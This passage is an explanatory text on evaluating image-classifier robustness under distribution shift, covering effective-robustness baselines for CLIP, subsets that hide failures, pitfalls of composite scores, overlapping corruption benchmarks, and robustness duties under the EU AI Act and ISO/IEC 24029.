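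Even if classifiers that are more accurate under the original conditions also do better on a benchmark, the benchmark can still give a good estimate of accuracy in places like the one where its images were taken. The criticism applies when researchers use the benchmark to decide whether a training method has stopped a classifier from relying on a shortcut.

### Failures hidden by the average

A single shifted test set can also contain some images on which the shortcut helps and others on which it harms. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for the images on which it harms with a method called OODSelect. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which shifted images each one classified correctly. They then searched for a subset of a given size on which shifted accuracy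 had the lowest correlation with standard accuracy. To avoid a result that fitted only the models used in the search, they measured the correlation on other models.

On wildlife-camera images from a new location, the correlation was 0.89 over the whole test set but −0.77 on a subset of about 1,000 images (16%). On chest X-rays from a new hospital system, it was 0.86 overall and −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 images (77%). In PACS, where the shifted images are sketches of everyday objects, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation had only 250 images (6%).

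It may seem odd that a relation can be negative on three-quarters of the images and positive overall. Suppose that a model with higher standard accuracy does 1 point worse than another on 77% of the images and 10 points better on the rest. Its overall lead is

0.23 × 10 − 0.77 × 1 = 1.5 points.

A correlation of −0.60 gives the direction of the relation and how consistent it is, but not how much accuracy is lost.

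The search picks the worst subset, so Salaudeen and colleagues made two comparisons. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero. General difficulty or random label errors are therefore unlikely to explain the result. Systematic label errors are harder to exclude. If the labels of one type of X-ray are usually wrong, better models will disagree with them more often and appear less accurate. The subsets also don't show what misled the models. In the X-ray subset, 68% of patients had a condition listed as "Pleural Other", compared with 61% overall. This difference could guide further investigation, but it does not identify a shortcut.

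### Baselines for models with different training data

*Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes OpenAI's comparison of CLIP with a ResNet-101 that had the same accuracy on ImageNet. As the test images became less like ImageNet, the ResNet's accuracy fell, while CLIP's stayed fairly high. This gain in effective robustness was much larger than the one or two points that extra data had brought on ImageNetV2 in the 2020 study by Taori and colleagues.

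Researchers disagreed at first about the cause. Feuer, Joshi and Hegde, in *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models*, saw the best recent models as evidence for training on images and text together. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) attributes the gain to the training images, and later results favor this view. According to *Interpreting CLIP* (2023), CLIP models trained on large web datasets are the most robust to shifts from ImageNet, but those trained on captioned ImageNet images are not robust, so captions alone evidently don't produce the effect. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also found that CLIP models' effective robustness on drawings and other renditions depended on the kinds of images they were trained on.

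If the models were trained on different data, though, it isn't clear which test set is the standard one. Suppose an ImageNet classifier scores 80% on ImageNet's test set and 60% on a test set of web images, while a web-trained model scores 70% and 75% on the same two sets. Both score 65% on a shifted set. The web-trained model looks more robust if ImageNet's test set is the standard, because it matches the ImageNet classifier on the shifted set despite scoring lower on the standard one, but the ImageNet classifier looks more robust if the web images are the standard.

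Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, found this reversal in real models. They compared ImageNet models with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs, and used ImageNetV2 as the shifted test set. Each kind of model mostly looked more robust when the standard test set came from the other kind's training data. Shi and colleagues therefore propose a baseline that depends on both standard accuracies, x and y:

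logit(β) = w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b.

The tester fits a plane instead of a line. The following figures are average effective robustness, in percentage points, for CLIP models trained on LAION images. The models used to determine the baseline included the 14 small ones but not the public ones.

| Shifted test set | Small models, ImageNet only | Small models, both test sets | Public models, ImageNet only | Public models, both test sets |
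|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 4.7 | 0.4 |
| ImageNet-R | 9.5 | −0.7 | 39.8 | 7.5 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.7 | −1.1 | 38.9 | −1.3 |
| ObjectNet | 4.2 | 1.8 | 6.9 | −1.4 |

Most of the CLIP models' apparent advantage disappears. Adding a second variable always improves the fit on the models used to estimate it, but here it also gave much better predictions for the public models, so the result isn't just an artifact of adding one. Shi and colleagues conclude that CLIP models have no better effective robustness than standard classifiers.

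CLIP does classify drawings much better than an ImageNet model with the same ImageNet accuracy, which helps someone who needs to label drawings. The LAION test set probably contains drawings, as LAION does, so accuracy on it already reflects some of CLIP's skill with them. The plane shows that the training data can account for most of the gain, which leaves little to attribute to the training method.

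The two-test-set baseline also requires knowing what each model was trained on, which rules out many commercial models. Some later work still uses the simpler method. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024), for example, measures CLIP against the line for ordinary ImageNet models. Results from this method are still informative if the report names the standard test set and the models used for the baseline.

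### Human accuracy as a reference

A baseline fitted to models shows what drop in accuracy is normal for models, but not how much of it is avoidable. To investigate this, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) measured human accuracy in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*. In a year-long experiment, they gathered all the valid labels for 40,000 images from ImageNet and ImageNetV2, then tested five trained people on the full 1,000-class task.

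The people were equally accurate on both test sets, while every model lost accuracy on ImageNetV2. The best models of 2020 matched the best person overall. On the 590 object classes, which exclude animals and other living things that take special knowledge to identify, people led the best model by 4 points on ImageNet and by 10 on ImageNetV2.

On the invented line used above, a person who classifies 95% of the images in each test set correctly would have an effective robustness of 5.4 points. A model with the same standard accuracy could exceed that only by doing better on the shifted images than on the standard ones. A score of 5 points is therefore close to the practical maximum at 95% standard accuracy, but a model with 60% standard accuracy and the same score would still be more than 8 points less accurate on the shifted images.

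This result can be consistent with the finding by Engstrom and colleagues that online workers selected ImageNetV2's images less often, because the tasks were different. Trained people who study an image carefully may identify an object that an online worker would pass over in a grid of 48 pictures. ImageNetV2's images can be somewhat harder to recognize and still contain enough information for the right answer.

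The size of the human lead is out of date. *When does dough become a bagel?* reports that by 2022 the best models exceeded 97% on ImageNet images with several valid labels, and that nearly half of their supposed mistakes were correct. The best models also beat people on most of LAION-C's distortions, so human accuracy is not an upper limit for every shift. The equal human scores on ImageNet and ImageNetV2 are still evidence that a careful observer need not lose any accuracy from the shift between these two test sets.

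## Why one robustness score is hard to give

Most robustness tests produce an accuracy, so a tester could average the accuracies into one score. Suppose the tester compares two bird classifiers, A and B, on five tests with 1,000 images each.

| Test | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| New data | 80% | 72% |
| Worst group | 60% | 70% |
| Swapped background | 75% | 72% |
| Altered brightness | 85% | 74% |
| Adversarial distortions | 0% | 40% |
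| Average of all five | 60% | 65.6% |
| Average without the adversarial test | 75% | 72% |

B has a higher average than A across all five tests, but A does better on average without the adversarial test. Neither lead is likely to be due to chance, since the margins of error are about 1.6 and 1.9 percentage points.

If the adversarial test has weight w and the other four share the rest equally, A scores 75(1 − w) and B scores 72(1 − w) + 40w. B leads when 40w is more than 3(1 − w), that is, when w is above about 7%. In a plain average of the five tests, w is 20%, so B leads.

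Any average score depends on a judgment about how much each kind of failure matters. With equal weights, a point gained under attack counts as much as a point gained in poor light. Equal weighting makes little sense for a wildlife camera that no outsider can reach, and it may give attacks too little weight for a program that blocks banned pictures.

When test results are weighted and combined into one score, a classifier that is better on every test comes first whatever the weights, but if two classifiers each lead on at least one test, the tester can put either first by giving enough weight to a test it leads on. A single score is therefore safest when classifiers that do better on one test also do better on the others, and researchers disagree about how often this happens.

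### Four tests of the same training methods

Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, checked whether any common training method helps under every kind of shift. They built four tests:

- ImageNet-R contains the paintings, toys and other renditions described earlier.
- StreetView StoreFronts contains pictures of 20 types of business, such as bakeries and banks, from Google Street View. The 200,000 training images come from the United States, Canada and Mexico in 2019, all taken with a new camera system. Each test set of about 10,000 images changes only the year, the camera or the country.
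- DeepFashion Remixed contains pictures of clothes. Each test set changes the size of the garment, the viewpoint, the zoom or how much of the garment is hidden.
- Real Blurry Images contains 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr.

"The Many Faces of Robustness" tests several changes to a ResNet-50 network: a larger network, self-attention (layers that relate distant parts of an image), pretraining on about 14 million labeled images, and several kinds of data augmentation. One kind, AugMix, combines simple changes, such as shifting the image or reducing its number of colors. Another, DeepAugment, distorts each image in unusual ways by passing it through a second network with altered internal values.

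The table gives the change in score, in points, compared with the plain ResNet-50. It also includes ImageNet-A, the set of photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified.

| Method | ImageNet-R | Real blur | ImageNet-A | Fashion | French storefronts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger network | +5.2 | +4.4 | +3.9 | +2.0 | – |
| Self-attention | +0.7 | +2.2 | +4.7 | +0.2 | – |
| Pretraining | +1.1 | +3.9 | +9.2 | +3.2 | – |
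| AugMix | +5.0 | +4.3 | +1.6 | +2.2 | +1.3 |
| DeepAugment | +6.1 | +4.5 | +1.3 | +1.2 | −2.4 |
| Adversarial training | −4.7 | −12.9 | −0.5 | – | – |

The best method depends on the test. Pretraining helped most on ImageNet-A but hardly at all on ImageNet-R, while DeepAugment did the reverse. On fashion images, most gains under the shift were no larger than the gains without it, so the methods made the networks better in general without making them more robust to the shift. The fashion results are given in mean average precision, a score for images that can have several labels, and the self-attention result among them comes from a different design.

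The clearest failure was on storefront images from France. The plain network's error rate was 27.2% on ordinary test images, between 27.7% and 28.6% on images from an older camera or earlier years, and 56.7% on the French images. AugMix, the best method tried, reduced the French error rate only to 55.4%. Hendrycks and colleagues could test only augmentation on the storefronts because they could keep each copy of the images for just 30 days. They point out that French buildings and storefronts look noticeably different. The language of the signs and the mix of businesses may also differ, so architecture may not explain the whole increase.

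### Simulated blur and real blur

The four tests were partly a reply to the 204-model study by Taori and colleagues, which found that robustness to synthetic changes poorly predicted robustness to natural ones. Hendrycks and colleagues report that every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on real blurry photographs. Among the ResNet-50 versions, the one that combined AugMix and DeepAugment did best on both.

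Across ten networks, error rates on simulated blur and on blur in real photographs had a correlation of about 0.88, so simulated blur was a good guide to which network did better. But it exaggerated the size of the improvements. AugMix and DeepAugment together lowered the error on simulated blur by 20 points, from 65% to 45%, but on real blur by only seven, from 58.7% to 51.7%.

Hendrycks and colleagues overstate their findings when they call them a "resounding validation" of synthetic tests. ImageNet-C already includes synthetic blur, so their result on real blur mainly shows that robustness to one kind of blur predicts robustness to the other. ImageNet-R is better evidence, because its cartoons and embroidery do not resemble any of ImageNet-C's corruptions. But the 204-model study also found that augmentation helped on ImageNet-R, and the results on French storefronts fit that study's more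 pessimistic conclusion. Together, the two studies suggest that training on synthetic changes helps when a shift affects texture and fine detail, but does little when the objects themselves look different.

### Evidence that methods help across shifts

A much larger study found more consistency. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, analyzed over 100,000 models, covering 26 methods and 168 pairs of training and test data. All but three of the pairs came from five datasets that record several attributes of each image, such as an object's shape, color and size. By choosing which images to include in training, the researchers could create three kinds of shift:

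- a spurious correlation, for example when 99% of the squares are red
- a shortage, when red objects of any shape are rare
- a gap, when no training image contains a blue object

In the test images, every combination of attributes was equally common. Methods that helped with one kind of shift tended to help with the others, even if they were designed for only one. Simple augmentation did best overall. A plain ResNet-18 trained from scratch averaged 62.4% accuracy on the five datasets, and with augmentation it averaged 69.8%. Two methods designed to protect the worst-performing group, including group-weighted training, averaged 61.6%.

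A single score would lose little information if this pattern held everywhere, but the three kinds of shift in the study are closely related. All three come from uneven coverage of the same few attributes, so more varied training images could plausibly help with each. The study included no adversarial distortions, and its five main datasets contain no shift comparable to a move to French streets.

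Augmentation also raised accuracy when there was no shift, so part of the shared benefit may be higher general accuracy, as with the fashion images. The two teams also asked different questions. A method can help with most shifts, as Jeon and colleagues found, and still fail on one, as Hendrycks and colleagues found.

The other three pairs used wildlife photographs, satellite images and tissue samples with natural shifts. On these, augmentation did not help networks trained from scratch, which averaged 51.2% with it and 53.9% without. It raised the average for networks pretrained on ImageNet from 61.6% to 68.3%. Without further training, seven web-trained models, including CLIP and GPT-4o, averaged 82.3% on the five controlled datasets but only 32.2% on the three natural ones. A composite score for these models would depend heavily on how many datasets of each type it included.

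Adversarial training is the clearest case of a method that improves results on one test and worsens them on others. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) tested 22 vision-language models on three kinds of difficult image: objects with misleading words attached, the photographs of ImageNet-A, and generated pictures of animals in odd situations. SigLIP 2 models did best overall. CLIP models fine-tuned to resist small pixel changes did worse than ordinary CLIP in most cases. The fine-tuned models scored 34.2% on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on photographs with misleading words.

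The audit compares averages for whole families of models, so differences in size or design may contribute to the gap. The generated pictures are also less natural than the paper's term "natural adversarial" suggests. An algorithm refined prompts such as "two green dogs wearing clothes stretching on a foggy day" until most of the resulting images fooled a classifier. Still, the result agrees with Hendrycks and colleagues' finding that adversarial training reduced accuracy on ImageNet-R and on images with real blur. Classifier B in the opening table likewise does better under attack and worse on new data.

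### Several changes at once

Even a full table of results for each change doesn't show how a classifier handles two changes together. Classifier A is right on 75% of images with swapped backgrounds and 85% of images with altered brightness, but its accuracy on dark images with swapped backgrounds could be far lower than either.

The tester also cannot add up the losses from separate shifts. Jeon and colleagues found that accuracy usually fell as they combined more shifts. Spurious correlations were an exception, because they lowered accuracy so much on their own that adding a shortage or a gap made almost no difference. A shortage and a gap together lowered accuracy less than a spurious correlation alone.

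The background of an image can also affect adversarial accuracy. In *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021) tested an adversarially trained network after giving all 1,000 cat images in CIFAR-10's test set a white background.

| Cat images | Original background | White background |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 71.0% | 74.2% |
| Under attack | 26.2% | 40.3% |

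The white background hardly changed this network's accuracy without an attack but raised it by 14 points under attack, so a test without an attack would not reveal the benefit. One possible reason is that the original backgrounds contained cues for other animals, which the attack could strengthen. When Tian and colleagues gave handwritten digits colored backgrounds, the attacked network tended to confuse digits that shared a color. The white background may also have hindered the attack directly, because white pixels already have the maximum value and an attacker can only darken them.

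Testing every combination of corruptions is impractical. The 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C form 105 pairs, and with five severities for each corruption, that makes 2,625 versions of every image. A tester can instead choose corruptions that occur together in use, such as darkness and snow for a wildlife camera in winter.

### Tests that measure the same ability

An average can also count one ability several times. Suppose the tester replaces the brightness test in the opening table with four similar ones, and each classifier scores the same on all four as on the original. A's average over the eight tests is now 69.4% and B's is 68.8%, so A moves ahead of B, though neither classifier has changed.

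Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, proposed a way to detect such duplication. They train one network on images with corruption 1, a second on images with corruption 2 and a third on clean images. Let R₁ and R₂ be the shares of its clean accuracy that a network keeps under each corruption. With N₁, N₂ and N₀ for the three networks, the overlap is

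O = ½ · { [R₂(N₁) − R₂(N₀)] / [R₂(N₂) − R₂(N₀)] + [R₁(N₂) − R₁(N₀)] / [R₁(N₁) − R₁(N₀)] },

with negative values set to zero. The first fraction compares the benefit of training on the other corruption with the benefit of training on the tested one. The second does the same in the opposite direction.

For example, suppose the clean-trained network keeps 50% of its accuracy under either corruption, and the other two networks each keep 90% under the corruption they trained on. If the network trained on corruption 1 keeps 80% under corruption 2, and the network trained on corruption 2 keeps 70% under corruption 1, the overlap is ½ · (30/40 + 20/40), or about 0.63. An overlap of 1 means that training on one corruption helps against the other as much as training on that other corruption does.

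Laugros and colleagues found large overlaps among ImageNet-C's noises, blurs, pixelation and JPEG compression. They then compared networks on two groups of corruptions, the first containing the three noises, four blurs and pixelation, and the second containing the other seven. The figures are corruption errors relative to AlexNet, as in the mean corruption error, so lower is better.

| Network | Eight overlapping corruptions | Other seven |
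|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 81 | 73 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 |
| ANT (trained on noise) | 60 | 68 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 |

All three methods improved more on the first group. The overlap also affects their ranking. Averaged over all 15 corruptions, ANT scores 63.7 and AugMix 65.5, so ANT looks better because lower scores are better. If the tester counts the eight overlapping corruptions as a single test, AugMix looks better, with 65.1 to ANT's 67.0.

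The researchers also found two changes that did not overlap with anything in ImageNet-C: a border of one shade around the image and a plain square covering part of it. DeepAugment had the lowest errors on both groups in the table, but it did worse than the ordinary network on these two changes. Its error was 60 with the border, compared with 53 for the ordinary network, and 72 with the square, compared with 63. Good results on ImageNet-C therefore don't guarantee that a network will match an ordinary one when part of the view is blocked.

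In a second paper, *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021), the same researchers used overlaps to sort 40 corruptions into six categories and measured how much accuracy 21 models lost under each corruption. The losses from two corruptions had an average correlation of 0.67 if both were in the same category and 0.10 if they were in different ones. Robustness to synthetic changes is evidently several abilities, which are too weakly correlated for a single score to summarize well.

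The choice of corruptions also determined how well a benchmark predicted natural shifts. The researchers assembled thousands of random benchmarks and compared those with six corruptions each. When the corruptions came from two categories, the average correlation with losses on ObjectNet was 0.70. When each came from a different category, it was 0.76. But variety was not always best. Two existing benchmarks predicted losses on ImageNetV2 better than the varied selections did, and losses on ImageNet-R worse. (These correlations use drops in accuracy, so they are not comparable with the 204-model study's figures for effective robustness.)

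### What composite scores are good for

A composite score is useful when its weights have a clear meaning, as they do in an expected accuracy. A composite with fixed tests and weights can also help a developer compare successive versions of a classifier, since a sudden fall in the score shows that something has gone wrong. A buyer with 200 candidates can use a composite to make a shortlist, as long as they then look at the separate results.

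A composite score can rise while the classifier gets worse for some users. Suppose a new version of classifier A scores 20% under attack instead of 0%, but only 50% on the worst group instead of 60%. Its average rises from 60% to 62%, but a biologist who studies birds in unusual places now gets more errors. An average can also hide differences within one test. In experiments by Tian and colleagues, one network kept 52.1% accuracy under attack across CIFAR-10's ten classes, but its accuracy was 71.6% on cars and 25.3% on cats.

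Weighting the tests equally doesn't give them equal influence on the combined score. Classifiers A and B differ by 40 points on the adversarial test and by at most 11 on any other, so the adversarial test largely determines their ranking. The tester could divide each test's scores by their spread, but a classifier's combined score would then depend on which other classifiers were compared.

Reporting only the lowest test result avoids having to choose weights but ignores the rest. On that measure A scores 0% and B 40%, and A would still score 0% if it became perfect on the other four tests. It is more useful to set a separate minimum for each test, such as at least 65% on the worst group. The tester should set these minimums before seeing the results.

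### A profile instead of a score

A report can list the result for each kind of change and show how the results are weighted. Here is such a profile for the two bird classifiers intended for a wildlife camera. Each figure comes from 1,000 images and has a margin of error at 95% confidence.

| Test | Conditions | Share of use | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New data | Daylight photographs from new sites | 80% | 80% ± 2.5 | 72% ± 2.8 |
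| Worst group | Waterbirds on land | 5% | 60% ± 3.0 | 70% ± 2.8 |
| Altered brightness | A quarter of the light, with sensor noise | 15% | 85% ± 2.2 | 74% ± 2.7 |
| Swapped background | Background from the other class | Diagnosis only | 75% ± 2.7 | 72% ± 2.8 |
| Adversarial | Maximum change 4/255, AutoAttack | None expected | 0% (at most 0.4) | 40% ± 3.0 |

Not tested: fog, snow, other camera models, stickers or printed objects, and any two changes together.

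The first three rows describe separate conditions of use, so the tester can combine them into an expected accuracy:

A: 0.80 × 80 + 0.05 × 60 + 0.15 × 85 = 79.8%

B: 0.80 × 72 + 0.05 × 70 + 0.15 × 74 = 72.2%

Classifier A is the better choice for this camera. The background test has no weight because nobody will paste birds onto other backgrounds while the camera is in use, but it helps explain errors in the worst group. A reader with a different purpose can change the weights. If the same classifiers sorted pictures that strangers upload, B would be more accurate once attackers supplied more than about 16% of the images.

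The profile should also give each classifier's accuracy on the unaltered versions of the edited images. A scores higher on darkened images than on new data because the darkened images came from the easier standard test set. Without A's accuracy on the unaltered images, readers can't tell how far it fell to reach 85%.

Without a list of untested conditions, a reader may assume that the classifier passed them. No list can be complete, but it should include any untested condition that is likely to occur in use or would make an error serious. Some definitions of robustness also cover more than accuracy. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (Basart, 2021) includes calibration and the ability to recognize unfamiliar kinds of object. These should be reported separately, since they are not accuracies and averaging them with accuracy scores would not make sense.

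### What the EU AI Act and ISO/IEC 24029 require

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, but it does not require a single robustness score (Future of Life Institute, *Article 15*). It also directs the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. The appropriate level depends on the system's purpose, so a score that is acceptable for one use may be too low for another.

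The European Commission's *Article 15* summarizes the other duties. Developers must state the system's accuracy and the metrics they used in the instructions for use. Systems should withstand errors, faults and inconsistencies, and developers must protect them against attacks, including adversarial examples. The summary places ordinary faults under robustness and adversarial examples under cybersecurity. Averaging over both would mix two requirements that the law separates, which is another reason to report them on different lines.

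These rules cover only some image classifiers. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists remote biometric identification and safety components in transport or robot-assisted surgery among the high-risk uses. A hobbyist's bird classifier would probably not count as high-risk.

The duties don't apply yet because an amending law postponed them. That law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). According to the European Parliament's guide *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as biometric identification, now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI built into regulated products (Annex I) apply from 2 August 2028.

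Developers also lack most of the technical standards meant to make these duties concrete. Under the law, a system that follows a harmonized standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirement, but by October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management. The rest, including any on robustness, were still in development. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also identifies legal shortcomings in the robustness provisions.

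The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, gives an overview of statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2, from 2023, covers formal methods, which prove that a network keeps a stated property over a stated range of inputs. The developer still has to choose the property and the range, just as a tester has to choose a perturbation budget.
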